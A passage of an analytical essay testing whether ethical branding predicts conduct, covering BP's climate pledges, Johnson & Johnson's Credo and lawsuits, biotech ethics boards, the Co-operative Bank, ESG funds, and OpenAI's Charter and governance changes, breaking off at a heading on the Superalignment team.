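Spending followed the same order. From 2010 to late 2018, BP put a little over 2% of its capital spending into clean energy, compared with 1.33% at Shell and about 0.2% each at ExxonMobil and Chevron. Part of BP's lead over the American companies probably comes from being European, since Li and colleagues suggest that stricter climate policies in Europe influenced both BP and Shell. Shell is therefore the fairer comparison, and BP's share was about one and a half times Shell's. The figures are rough because none of the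 companies disclosed its clean energy spending consistently.

BP's branding did predict somewhat different investment, but almost 98% of its capital spending still went outside clean energy. Its renewable power capacity was the largest of the four companies', but was equivalent to only about two large gas-fired power stations. In 2019, the year it pledged to shift investment away from fossil fuels, BP acquired another 58,000 square kilometres for oil and gas exploration. ExxonMobil, which had the least green image of the four, cut its oil and gas production the most, by about 17% between 2011 and 2020, and was the only one whose production fell consistently. Market conditions explain that decline better than any concern for the climate.

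### The 2020 pledge and its reversal

In 2020 BP made a much more demanding promise. It said it would cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030 and raise its low-carbon spending from $750 million to $5 billion a year. Li and colleagues found that BP was the only one of the four companies with a concrete strategy for moving beyond fossil fuels. The promise was costly because it meant giving up production that was likely to be profitable.

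In early 2023, after a year of very high energy prices, BP reduced the planned cut to about 25%. In February 2025 it abandoned the cut, announced higher spending on oil and gas, and sharply reduced its planned investment in low-carbon energy. That month the activist hedge fund Elliott Management took a stake in the company, which added to the pressure on it.

BP has since moved further in the same direction. Meg O'Neill, who became chief executive in April 2026, has put its US biogas business and its British North Sea oil and gas assets up for sale. Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026) reports that in October BP announced a charge of $3 billion to $4.5 billion on its transition businesses, which include electric-vehicle charging, bioenergy and renewable power. BP used to have a division called "gas and low carbon energy", but since July its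 only main divisions have been Upstream and Downstream (Mishra, 2026, *BP announces two-segment overhaul to simplify operations*).

BP has therefore drifted in its wording, its structure and its conduct. Its relative drift is smaller, because Shell also weakened its climate targets in 2024. ExxonMobil and Chevron had promised much less, so they had less to abandon. The size of the October charge shows that BP had invested billions of dollars in keeping its promise. A company interested only in its image would be unlikely to invest that much. The promise lasted until oil became more profitable and investors lost patience with the returns on clean energy.

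Process safety remains a concern. In September 2022, a fire killed two workers at the Toledo refinery, which BP still operated. O'Neill is due to present a new strategy on 15 December 2026 (The Business Index, *BP's Meg O'Neill Heads Into Her First Strategy Reveal*, 2026). She has already said that BP must cut costs and tighten its capital spending (The Irish Times, *BP CEO says company must sharpen financial discipline*, 2026). Earlier budget cuts contributed to the Texas City explosion, so BP's figures for leaks and overdue maintenance will deserve at least as much attention as its injury rate.

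## Johnson and Johnson and the early stem-cell companies: credos and ethics boards

Johnson & Johnson, an American maker of drugs and medical devices, has had an ethical brand for much longer than BP. In 1943 its chairman, Robert Wood Johnson, wrote a one-page statement called Our Credo. The version on its website begins with a "first responsibility" to patients, doctors, nurses, parents and everyone else who uses its products. Employees come next, followed by communities and finally stockholders, who should receive a fair return.

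Johnson presented the Credo at the board meeting where he announced that the company would sell shares to the public, according to NJBIZ's *J&J marks 80th anniversary of celebrated 'Our Credo'*. Outside investors could therefore know that the Credo ranked them last, but Johnson did not expect this to hurt them. He had already ranked customers first and stockholders last in a pamphlet for other business leaders, where he appealed to industry's "enlightened self-interest" (Kilmer House's *The Writing of Our Credo* reprints the passage).

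### The Tylenol recall

In September 1982 someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by Johnson and Johnson's McNeil subsidiary, and seven people in the Chicago area died. The poisoned capsules came from two factories, so the company concluded that the poisoner had tampered with them after they left the factories.

On 5 October Johnson & Johnson recalled all Tylenol capsules, 31 million bottles with a retail value of over $100 million. Moore (1982) reported in *The fight to save Tylenol* that the recall cost about $100 million before tax, mostly to buy back the bottles and ship them to disposal points. The company's quarterly earnings fell to 51 cents a share from 78 cents a year earlier.

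The chairman, James Burke, argued for a recall before the authorities wanted one. The FBI thought a recall would encourage the poisoner, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought it might cause more anxiety than it relieved. The FDA changed its mind only after an apparent copycat poisoning in California. Burke could have used the officials' advice as an excuse to wait, so the recall is good evidence that the company was willing to spend money on safety.

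The recall was also good business. Tylenol had supplied 15% to 20% of the company's profits. Its sales had initially dropped by 80%, so many of the recalled capsules would not have sold anyway. Burke also worried about the parent company's name. Fewer than 1% of consumers knew that Johnson & Johnson owned Tylenol before the poisonings, but more than 47% did afterwards. Fortune's *The day poisoned Tylenol killed three people* (2024) notes that the brand later regained its dominance.

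Admirers usually credit the Credo. An opinion article in SHINE, for example, points out that around the time Burke became chief executive, he told colleagues to recommit to it or "tear it off the wall". Moore's long account, written within weeks of the recall and full of interviews with executives, never mentions the Credo. It could still have shaped what Burke considered normal, but the company may also have connected the recall to the Credo later.

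Competitors faced similar choices in 1986. After another fatal poisoning that February, Johnson & Johnson stopped selling non-prescription capsules. SmithKline withdrew three brands of capsules in March because of tampering, and Bristol-Myers withdrew all its non-prescription capsules in June after poisoned Excedrin killed two people. Neither company was known for anything like the Credo. They may have been following Johnson & Johnson's example, in which case its brand improved the whole industry, or they may have seen that recalls were good for business.

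### The record since then

McNeil handled a less visible problem very differently. In 2009 it had contractors pose as shoppers and buy up defective packets of Motrin, another painkiller, instead of announcing a recall. In April 2010 it recalled more than 130 million bottles of liquid medicine for infants and children. Customers had been reporting dark specks in some bottles since 2009, and the specks turned out to be metal. The medicines came from the plant in Fort Washington, Pennsylvania, where McNeil's managers had worked through the 1982 crisis. In 2015 McNeil pleaded guilty to selling adulterated medicine and paid $25 million.

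In August 2010 another subsidiary, DePuy, recalled a metal hip implant that surgeons had put into about 93,000 patients. The ball and socket could shed metal particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. In British records, roughly one in eight patients had needed the implant replaced within five years. DePuy had stopped selling it in Australia in 2009, after that country's registry reported high failure rates, but kept selling it elsewhere for months. In 2013 the company agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle some 8,000 American claims.

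That same month, Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay more than $2.2 billion to the federal government and the states over its marketing of Risperdal, an antipsychotic, and two other drugs. Its Janssen subsidiary pleaded guilty to promoting Risperdal for elderly people with dementia, a use the FDA had not approved. Antipsychotics increase the risk of death in these patients. The company denied the separate civil allegations, including that it paid kickbacks to a pharmacy business that supplied nursing homes.

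Johnson and Johnson also agreed in 2021 to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had illegally marketed opioid painkillers (Fortune, *Johnson and Johnson, distributors reach $26 billion settlement with states over opioids*, 2021). In a separate $230 million settlement with New York, it agreed to end all opioid sales in the United States (Katersky and Lenthang, *Johnson & Johnson to end sale of opioids*, 2021). By May 2026, states and localities had received about $2.6 billion under the national settlement (BrownGreer, *National Opioid Settlements Dashboard*, 2026).

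The talc litigation is harder to judge. Tens of thousands of women say the company's baby powder contained asbestos and gave them ovarian cancer. The company denies both, but stopped selling the talc version in the United States in 2020 and worldwide in 2023. In July 2026 it offered $5.5 billion to settle about 76,000 claims, or roughly $72,000 each, if at least 95% of claimants took part. Johnson & Johnson (2026) stressed that a federal court had just ordered the plaintiffs to explain why it should not dismiss their cases, because they had withdrawn their experts on what caused individual women's cancers. The plaintiffs' lawyers called the deal "long-delayed justice", according to Law360's *J&J, Ovarian Cancer Talc Claimants Unveil $5.5B Global Deal*.

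Juries have disagreed as well. One in Los Angeles cleared the company over three women's deaths, while another in California awarded $966 million to one family in October 2025. The proposed settlement doesn't cover mesothelioma, a cancer strongly linked to asbestos, and a Massachusetts jury has since awarded $1.9 million in one such case.

Whether talc causes ovarian cancer is unsettled, so the company's conduct under suspicion is a better test of the Credo. Reuters reported in 2018 that tests had sometimes found small amounts of asbestos in the company's talc between 1971 and the early 2000s, and that the company had not told regulators about all of them. The company disputes this account. From 2021 it moved its talc liabilities into new subsidiaries and put them into bankruptcy, which would have limited what claimants could seek in court. Johnson & Johnson's *Form 10-Q* (2026) describes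 this as an effort to resolve the litigation quickly for most claimants. Claims Journal's *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims* (2026) recounts critics' objection that one of the world's most profitable companies was using rules meant for bankrupt ones. Trying to limit the claims this way was an odd way to treat people whom the Credo ranks first, whether or not talc causes cancer. Courts dismissed all three bankruptcies.

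### Penalties across the drug industry

A company's record of scandals is hard to judge without its competitors' records for comparison. Arnold, Stewart and Beck (2020) added up the penalties that 26 large drug companies paid for illegal activities between 2003 and 2016. They found that 22 of the companies had paid penalties, totalling more than $33 billion after adjusting for inflation. The most common offences were pricing violations, marketing for unapproved uses and kickbacks.

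Johnson & Johnson paid the third-largest amount, about $2.7 billion, after GlaxoSmithKline ($9.8 billion) and Pfizer ($2.9 billion). Abbott was fourth, at $2.5 billion.

Larger companies have more opportunities to break the law, so it also helps to divide penalties by revenue. Johnson & Johnson's sales over those 14 years were roughly $860 billion, so its penalties were about 0.3% of revenue. The same rough calculation gives 0.4% for Pfizer and more than 1.5% for GlaxoSmithKline. By this measure, Johnson & Johnson did better than most of the ten companies with the largest penalties. However, only about two-fifths of its sales came from drugs, with the rest from devices and consumer products. Its penalties were about 0.7% of its drug sales, which is unremarkable for this group.

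The totals also stop before the opioid settlements, in which Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $5 billion, close to the $4.25 billion agreed to by Teva, a generic drug maker. They seem to exclude payments to injured patients too, because Merck's 2007 settlement over Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, was $4.85 billion, more than twice Merck's total in the study. The Good Jobs First list includes both the opioid and Vioxx settlements.

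The comparison group is also hard to define. Arnold told Buntz (2020) that all large drug companies say they are focused on patients' welfare. Merck's president said in 1950 that medicine was for people and not for profits, a line the company has repeated ever since. The Credo is older and more famous than most such statements, but neither it nor the company's record on penalties separates Johnson & Johnson cleanly from its competitors.

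### Advertised values and perceived integrity

Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales tested the value of such statements across many industries in *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015). They recorded which values each S&P 500 company advertised on its website. About 85% of the companies had a section on corporate culture. Innovation appeared on 80% of the sites, and integrity and respect on 70%. None of the advertised values, including integrity, was reliably related to the company's financial performance.

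They then used surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which asks employees whether they agree that management's actions match its words and that managers are honest and ethical in business. Companies where employees agreed more strongly did perform better. A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived integrity went with an increase of about 0.19 standard deviations in Tobin's Q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of its assets.

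The result is a correlation, and causation may partly run the other way, since employees probably think better of their managers when business is good. The companies had also applied for a ranking of good employers, so they were not typical. Financial performance also doesn't measure safety, since a company can treat its staff honestly and still sell a dangerous product. But the first finding fits Spence's account of signals, since any company can claim integrity on its website.

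Guiso and colleagues also found lower perceived integrity at publicly traded companies than at private ones. Johnson wrote the Credo just before his company went public. The company still displays it on its walls, but since going public it has kept the Credo's wording far more consistently than it has followed it.

### Two ethics boards in biotechnology

Around 1998 to 2000, two small biotechnology companies, Geron and Advanced Cell Technology (ACT), invited outsiders to judge their conduct. Both worked on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining the cells meant destroying embryos a few days old. Congress had banned federal funding for such work, so companies paid for much of it, without the oversight that comes with federal money.

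Geron, a California company, helped fund the University of Wisconsin team that first isolated human embryonic stem cells. In 1998 it set up an ethics advisory board of five scholars of ethics and religion, chaired by the theologian Karen Lebacqz. In 1999 the board published conditions for the research. For example, couples who donated embryos had to give informed consent, nobody should use the work to clone a person, and the company should consider whether poorer people would have access to any treatments.

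The board could recommend these conditions, but Geron's managers decided whether to follow them. The board also could not decide whether the research should begin, because Geron was already funding it when the board was formed. In *Private Ethics Boards and Public Debate* (1999), the philosopher Carol Tauer questioned whether a company's own board could substitute for public deliberation.

Advanced Cell Technology (ACT), in Massachusetts, wanted to clone human embryos to produce stem cells that matched a patient's tissue. Its chief executive, Michael West, had founded Geron. ACT's ethics board, led by Ronald Green of Dartmouth College, considered whether the cloning was acceptable and then worked out terms for the women who supplied eggs. Donors had to be at least 24 and already have a child, and ACT paid them about $4,000 for their time. By setting these terms, the board influenced how ACT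 treated donors, but its authority depended on the company's consent.

One member, the bioethicist Glenn McGee, resigned in 2000 and later complained that the company treated the board as a rubber stamp. Carl Elliott, in *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001), warned more generally that paid ethicists may appear to oversee a company while serving to improve its image. Green and other members, who by then included Tauer, defended themselves in *Overseeing Research on Therapeutic Cloning* (2002). They fairly noted that the government did little to oversee privately funded cloning, so the realistic alternative to a private board was often no board.

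The boards had much less influence over money and publicity. In August 2006 ACT, whose shares were trading for less than a dollar, announced a way to obtain stem cells without destroying embryos, and the share price rose several-fold. But the researchers had taken most of the cells from each embryo and destroyed all 16 embryos in the experiment. They inferred from the results that removing a single cell would work. Critics accused the company of misleading the public, and the journal *Nature* had to correct its own press release. Two years later ACT almost ran out of cash and survived by issuing more shares and debt.

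In 2010 Geron began the first approved trial of a treatment made from embryonic stem cells, for people with recent spinal cord injuries. In November 2011, after treating only a few patients, it closed its whole stem-cell programme to save money for its cancer drugs, although it still expected to end the year with more than $150 million. Geron promised to keep monitoring the trial patients, but some advocates for people with spinal injuries felt that it had raised their hopes and then abandoned them for financial reasons.

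Companies without ethics boards often drop expensive research, so Geron's decision is not evidence that it had become worse than its competitors. The decision does show that advising a company on how to do research gives outsiders no control over what it funds, a limit that also matters for DeepMind's ethics board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power on paper because it can elect directors. Geron's abandoned treatment went back into trials in 2015, after a subsidiary of BioTime, which West then ran, had bought the programme.

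## The Co-operative Bank and ethical investment funds

Britain's Co-operative Bank was founded in 1872 and in 1992 belonged to the co-operative movement, whose shops are owned by their members. That year it surveyed its customers about where they did and did not want their money to go, and turned the answers into a public list of businesses it would refuse. According to *The Co-operative Bank's Greatest Hits*, a history by the customer campaign Save Our Bank, the first policy excluded companies that tested cosmetics on animals, armed oppressive regimes or violated human rights.

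The bank consulted its customers about its ethical rules every few years. *Our Ethical Policy*, an early web version of the rules, gives the share of customers who supported each rule. Support for the animal welfare rules was between 83% and 88%. *Co-op turns away £1bn on principle* reports that about 80,000 customers answered the fifth consultation, after which the bank also began to refuse producers of the most polluting biofuels.

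Trade associations for two of the excluded industries, chemicals and cosmetics, took the bank to court and lost, according to The Independent. The policy cost the bank very little. For 2002 it estimated that its ethical stance had lost it £4.38 million but attracted customers who brought in £30 million in profit (The Independent, *Co-op Bank's ethical stance adds £25.6m to profits*). In 2003 it turned away business worth £6.6 million, including £709,500 from firms that armed oppressive regimes and £512,500 from fossil-fuel extraction (Personnel Today, 2004).

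These are the bank's own estimates, and some of those customers might have come anyway. If the figures are roughly right, the policy earned the bank about seven pounds for every pound it gave up. The bank did refuse business, but that is weak evidence that it would have sacrificed profit for its principles.

### The Britannia merger

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and repaid its debts. Suppose a bank has made £100 of loans using £92 of deposits, so its capital is £8. If £5 of the loans go bad, it has £3 left, and a few more bad loans would leave it unable to repay its depositors. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital. Most banks that fall below it can sell new shares, but the Co-operative Bank was owned by a mutual, so it had to rely mainly on its own profits, which averaged only £67 million a year before 2009.

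In August 2009 the Co-operative Bank merged with the Britannia Building Society, a mortgage lender more than twice its size. About half of Britannia's lending was outside ordinary mortgages, including £3.7 billion of corporate loans, mostly on commercial property. Ten groups of borrowers together owed more than £1.4 billion, compared with Britannia's total capital of £1.6 billion.

*Failings in management and governance* (Kelly, 2014), an independent review commissioned by the bank and its parent, found that the checks on these corporate loans before the merger had been "cursory". The bank had allowed £284 million for losses on the loans, but by June 2013 it had written them down by £802 million. It also lost almost £300 million on an abandoned computer system, while regulators were demanding more capital from every bank, and especially from this one. In June 2013 the bank announced that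 it was £1.5 billion short of capital.

Kelly was scathing about the people in charge. Elected representatives of the co-operative's members had the final say over the bank, and few of them knew much about banking. Just after the merger, the bank's own board had 22 members, only a minority of them independent professionals. Kelly thought its chair plainly lacked the experience for the job. The new chief executive came from Britannia and had never worked in a bank. He had run Britannia while it was building up the risky loans, which may be why the merged bank was slow to deal with them. Managers tended "to promote good news and to delay bad news", and they ignored repeated warnings from the regulator. They began negotiating to buy another 632 branches from Lloyds while the merger was still unfinished.

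Kelly did not blame co-operative principles, only the way the group had put them into practice since 2001.

### Ethical but not prudent

The bank's ethical policy could not have prevented any of this. It governed whom the bank would finance and did not promise safety, though some people may have taken "ethical" to mean "safe". A loan on an office block could meet every rule about arms, animals and oil and still never be repaid. The bank broadly kept its promise about its borrowers but failed to look after its depositors' money.

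The policy also did not ensure that the bank treated its own customers well. Like other British banks, it mis-sold payment protection insurance, which is meant to cover a borrower's repayments after illness or redundancy. By mid-2013 it had set aside £269 million for compensation, about 40 times the value of the business it had refused on ethical grounds in 2003. Kelly called this "a disappointing outcome for an avowedly ethical bank".

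Banks without an ethical brand had failed on a far larger scale. Northern Rock relied on borrowing from financial markets, and the government nationalised it in February 2008 after it could no longer get that funding. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) needed £45.5 billion of public money after buying much of the Dutch bank ABN Amro. Lloyds needed about £20 billion when it took over HBOS, which was failing. In 2008, the Co-operative Bank fared better than any of them because most of its funding came from its own depositors.

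The Co-operative Bank then made a similar mistake by merging with Britannia. The BBC's *What went wrong at the Co-op Bank?* compares the merger with RBS's purchase of ABN Amro and Lloyds's purchase of HBOS. The Co-operative Bank had less excuse, since it signed the merger agreement in January 2009, three months after the government rescued RBS. Its losses fell on its owner and bondholders rather than on taxpayers, but HSBC, which had no ethical brand, also needed no government capital. An ethical brand was therefore a poor guide to which British banks were prudent.

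### What survived each change of owner

To fill the gap, the Co-operative Group gave up 70% of the bank in late 2013 to investors, including hedge funds that had bought the bank's debt. By September 2017 the Group had no stake left. Coventry Building Society agreed to buy the bank for £780 million in 2024 and completed the purchase in January 2025, which MoneyAge's *Coventry Building Society completes Co-op Bank acquisition* describes as a return to mutual ownership.

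The bank kept its main exclusions through both changes of ownership. Under the investors, it consulted its customers again and renewed its ethical policy. *Co-op Bank refreshes ethical policy* reports that customers raised payday lending and gambling as new concerns. The Customer Union for Ethical Banking, an independent customers' group that has often criticised the bank, concluded that the bank made mistakes in those years but kept to its position on fossil fuels. The policy still ruled out companies that arm oppressive regimes when Ethical Consumer assessed it after the Coventry purchase.

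Outside specialist auditors used to review the Co-operative Bank's ethical decisions, but this stopped around 2012, while the Co-operative Group still owned the bank. The later owners have not brought the audits back.

The bank now refuses far fewer businesses on ethical grounds. The Customer Union for Ethical Banking reports that it turned away three of the 297 businesses that staff referred for ethical screening in 2025, compared with 35 businesses in 2011 and 42 in 2012. The bank says that unsuitable companies have learned not to apply and that it now concentrates on smaller, simpler businesses. The second explanation is plausible, since Blue and Green Tomorrow's *Co-operative Bank customers to have their say on ethical banking policy* reports that the chief executive announced that strategy soon after the 2013 rescue. But laxer screening would produce the same figures, and without an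 audit outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. In 2026 the bank said only that it was reviewing how much outside assurance its sustainability reporting needs.

Coventry, the bank's new owner, had promised before the merger to aim for net zero emissions by 2040. Customers hoped the bank would adopt the same date, but the combined group chose 2050.

Hedge funds have no obvious attachment to animal welfare, so they probably kept the policy because it attracted customers, who could easily leave. The case is good evidence that a profitable promise can survive a change of owners. It is much weaker evidence about promises that cost money, which are the ones at issue in OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's stock-market listing.

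### Testing funds that claim to be responsible

One bank is a very small sample, but there are hundreds of ESG funds, which invest people's savings partly on environmental, social and governance grounds. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2022), in *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?*, tested whether these funds hold better-behaved companies. They compared 147 American ESG funds with 2,428 other funds run by the same 74 investment firms between 2010 and 2018. Comparing funds from the same firm in the same year removes differences between firms.

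For each fund, the researchers calculated the share of its money invested in companies that the federal government had penalised that year. A fund with $10 in companies penalised for breaking labour law and $30 in companies that were not would score 25%. They then adjusted for factors such as the fund's age, size and mix of industries.

| Type of violation | Average share, all funds | ESG funds compared with others |
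|---|---|---|
| Any | 50.5% | 2.6 points higher |
| Labour | 36.9% | 3.8 points higher |
| Environmental | 15.1% | No significant difference |
| Consumer protection | 13.1% | 2.3 points lower |

For every $1,000 invested, an ESG fund had about $38 more than a non-ESG fund in companies that had broken labour law. The gap is modest, but it is the opposite of what the ESG label suggests. The companies in ESG funds did not have lower carbon emissions either.

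The ESG funds did hold companies with higher ESG scores, which commercial rating firms sell to investors. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that these scores rose with the amount a company disclosed about itself but were unrelated to its record of violations. Fund managers who relied on the scores could therefore have unintentionally bought companies with worse records.

The evidence that ESG funds charge more is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. On average, their fees were about 0.06 percentage points higher, which was not a statistically significant difference. The difference was clear only among ESG funds without a "Low Carbon" label from Morningstar, a firm that rates funds.

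If ESG funds prefer large companies, they will look worse for that reason alone, because large companies have more workplaces and so more chances to break the law. *Active Management and Sustainability Performance of US Mutual Funds* (Vorobeva, Hoffmann and Verriest, 2025) repeated the analysis with 180 ESG funds and data up to 2022, and adjusted for company size. ESG funds still held more companies with violations, but the difference in the size of the penalties disappeared.

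In *How green is green?*, Jin, Michaely and Wang (2025) found a more favourable result on emissions. The companies in ESG funds emitted 36% less than those in the market indexes used as the funds' benchmarks, and also less than those in similar ordinary funds. Over 90% of the reduction came from avoiding or cutting back on 25 very heavy emitters, which make up about 2% of holdings. Apart from these companies, ESG funds were no greener than their benchmarks, and they showed no significant advantage on employee safety. The two studies partly disagree because they compare ESG funds with different things, and an ESG fund can be greener than the market without being greener than its manager's other funds.

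Jin and colleagues' result also fits the experience of the Co-operative Bank. Refusing to deal with a short list of companies is easy to do and check, but picking companies that treat people well is much harder, and investors have trouble finding out whether a fund has done it.

Averages may also hide how the best funds differ from the rest. Lowry, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Are All ESG Funds Created Equal?*, argue that ESG funds whose managers have strong incentives to engage with companies invest differently from other ESG funds. Some funds might buy shares in badly behaved companies to reform them. Raghunandan and Rajgopal looked for signs of such reform and found that companies with more ESG funds among their shareholders disclosed more about their emissions but did not otherwise improve.

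A more basic objection is that many ESG funds never set out to reduce harm. *Making ESG Real* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2022) criticises them for weighing the risks that social and environmental problems pose to companies, rather than the harm that companies do. Such a fund might sensibly ignore a $20,000 safety fine because the fine has no effect on profits. The Co-operative Bank's customers could mistake its ethics for financial prudence, and these funds' customers can make the opposite mistake. However, Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest ESG funds in their sample and found that 22 presented ESG issues as reasons in themselves to buy or avoid a company.

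### Signing the UN principles

Investment managers can also make a public commitment that covers their whole firm. The Principles for Responsible Investment, launched with United Nations backing in 2006, commit signatories to consider ESG issues when they invest and to use their influence as shareholders. A senior executive signs, and the firm pays a small fee and reports each year on what it has done. By 2020 signatories managed more than $120 trillion.

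Kim and Yoon compared actively managed American funds before and after their managers signed the UN Principles for Responsible Investment (*Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG*, 2021). New money added an extra 4.9% to the funds' size each quarter for the six quarters after signing. If that compounded, a fund would end up about a third larger than it otherwise would have. Kim and Yoon acknowledge that other causes may have contributed to the increase.

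The funds' ESG scores from all three rating firms did not improve after they signed. Signatories had not been better than other funds before signing, so a signature did not indicate a more responsible manager, and signing did not make managers more responsible. The only exception was funds that pick shares by computer model, which improved slightly. Signatories also became more likely to vote with company management on social issues.

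The principles had much the same weakness as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Their administrators set no minimum requirements until 2018 and expelled nobody until 2020. Spence's account implies that investors should learn little from a signature any manager can give, yet they rewarded signatories generously.

The main difficulty with this study is that it uses ESG scores to measure conduct. If those scores mostly measure disclosure, as Raghunandan and Rajgopal found, flat scores can't prove that conduct stayed the same. Kim and Yoon also concede that they may have missed real efforts, such as private conversations with companies.

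Still, later evidence supports the suspicion that investors respond more to a fund's label than to the companies it holds. Vorobeva and colleagues found that after 2016 ESG-labelled funds attracted significantly more money, while the record of a fund's companies had no significant effect on its inflows. Vorobeva (2025), in *Saving Energy*, also found signs of relative drift among 4,183 actively managed funds. All moved closer to copying the market between 2011 and 2022, but after 2018 ESG funds moved further than the rest. Copying the market is cheaper than investigating companies, and a fund that copied it could keep its label and the customers the label had attracted.

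## OpenAI: from safety-minded non-profit to large company

An investment firm gives up almost nothing by signing a set of principles, but OpenAI's founders made promises that seemed to require much more of them. When Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015, they made it a non-profit, so no shareholder could demand a return. They wrote that AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly, and that the world would need a leading laboratory willing to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They also said they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

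### The Charter's promise to a rival

In 2018 OpenAI set out its principles in a Charter, which was still on its website in August 2026. The Charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In it, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less in future.

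OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. It feared a race in which nobody had time for precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

This promise is close to a credible signal in Spence's model, because giving up the race would be a much greater sacrifice for a company that wanted to win than for one that only wanted somebody to build AGI safely. But OpenAI reserved the right to decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI. The promise also suits a race with one clear leader. If four labs are a few months apart, several could meet the condition at once, and the Charter doesn't specify which one OpenAI should help.

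OpenAI has never announced that a competitor met the condition, but Brockman, now its president, told reporters in September 2026 that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If he is right, competitors with similar models were probably within two years of AGI by 2024 or 2025, and OpenAI kept competing with all of them. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) leaves out the promise to a rival and writes only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

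### Raising money under a cap

Donors pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. In March 2019 it created a company under the non-profit to raise the much larger sums it needed for computing. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The cap would matter only if OpenAI was extremely successful, which was the outcome its founders had in mind.

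On paper, the non-profit's board kept all its control over safety. It governed the company, and investors and staff signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when their interests conflicted with the mission. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) added that the non-profit could cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

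In practice, the board now had to contend with investors and employees who would lose money if it used these powers. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and later committed far more, and employees received shares in the profits. OpenAI had promised in its Charter that it would always act to minimize such conflicts of interest among its employees and backers.

### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 OpenAI employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because they were about to sell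 shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Within five days the directors had agreed to take Altman back. Of the four who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

It is unclear whether the dispute was about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to investigate, found that a breakdown in trust led to Altman's dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts can be true, because directors who don't trust what they are told about safety cannot oversee it, even if no particular product worries them.

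The crisis is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI was about to do something dangerous, but much better evidence of how its governance structure worked in practice. The board used its strongest power, and staff and investors reversed the decision in less than a week without any change to the rules. OpenAI later strengthened its formal oversight. In 2024 the new board created a Safety and Security Committee, which gained the power to delay a release later that year. But any director considering a delay now knew that the last board to overrule the chief executive had been largely replaced.

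### The public benefit corporation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. It argued that investors putting in large sums wanted ordinary shares. Critics, including former employees, appealed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which exclude "the private gain of any person", and Altman's 2017 remark that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. It also objected that safeguards Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024.

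After talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control, and it completed the restructuring that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake then worth around $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring removed the caps on profit, so the Foundation gave up its claim to profits above them.

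The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, although most of the same people sit on both boards. Under a condition obtained by the Delaware attorney general, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security issues. This goes well beyond the state's ordinary law for public benefit corporations. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

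Under the 2019 structure, OpenAI's mission came ahead of profit on every question. It now does so only on safety and security, but its priority there is firmer because OpenAI has made a commitment to public officials, who are harder to ignore than the board was in 2023. Those officials deserve much of the credit for the firmer commitment, since OpenAI's own proposal would have ended the non-profit's control.

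### Eight years of mission statements

American charities state their mission in their annual tax filings. Fortune (2026) compared OpenAI's filings since 2016, when its goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

| Filing for | Safety | Financial return | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Help the world build safe AI | No need for one | Share plans and capabilities |
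| 2018–2020 | Help the world build safe AI | No need for one | Not mentioned |
| 2021–2023 | Develop and deploy safe AI; from 2022, AI that "safely" benefits humanity | No need for one | Not mentioned |
| 2024 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

OpenAI's current mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies the accountability of non-profits, told Fortune that it will be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organization's mission mentions safety.

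The removal of "safely" is a smaller change than it looks. OpenAI's 2018 Charter used almost the same short mission sentence, followed by detailed promises about safety, and the Delaware condition gives directors a duty on safety regardless of the mission's wording. The removal of the line about financial return probably matters more. That line had been untrue in practice for some years, so dropping it made the filing more accurate, but it was also the founders' main explanation of why people could trust OpenAI to put safety ahead of its own interests.

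### The Superalignment team

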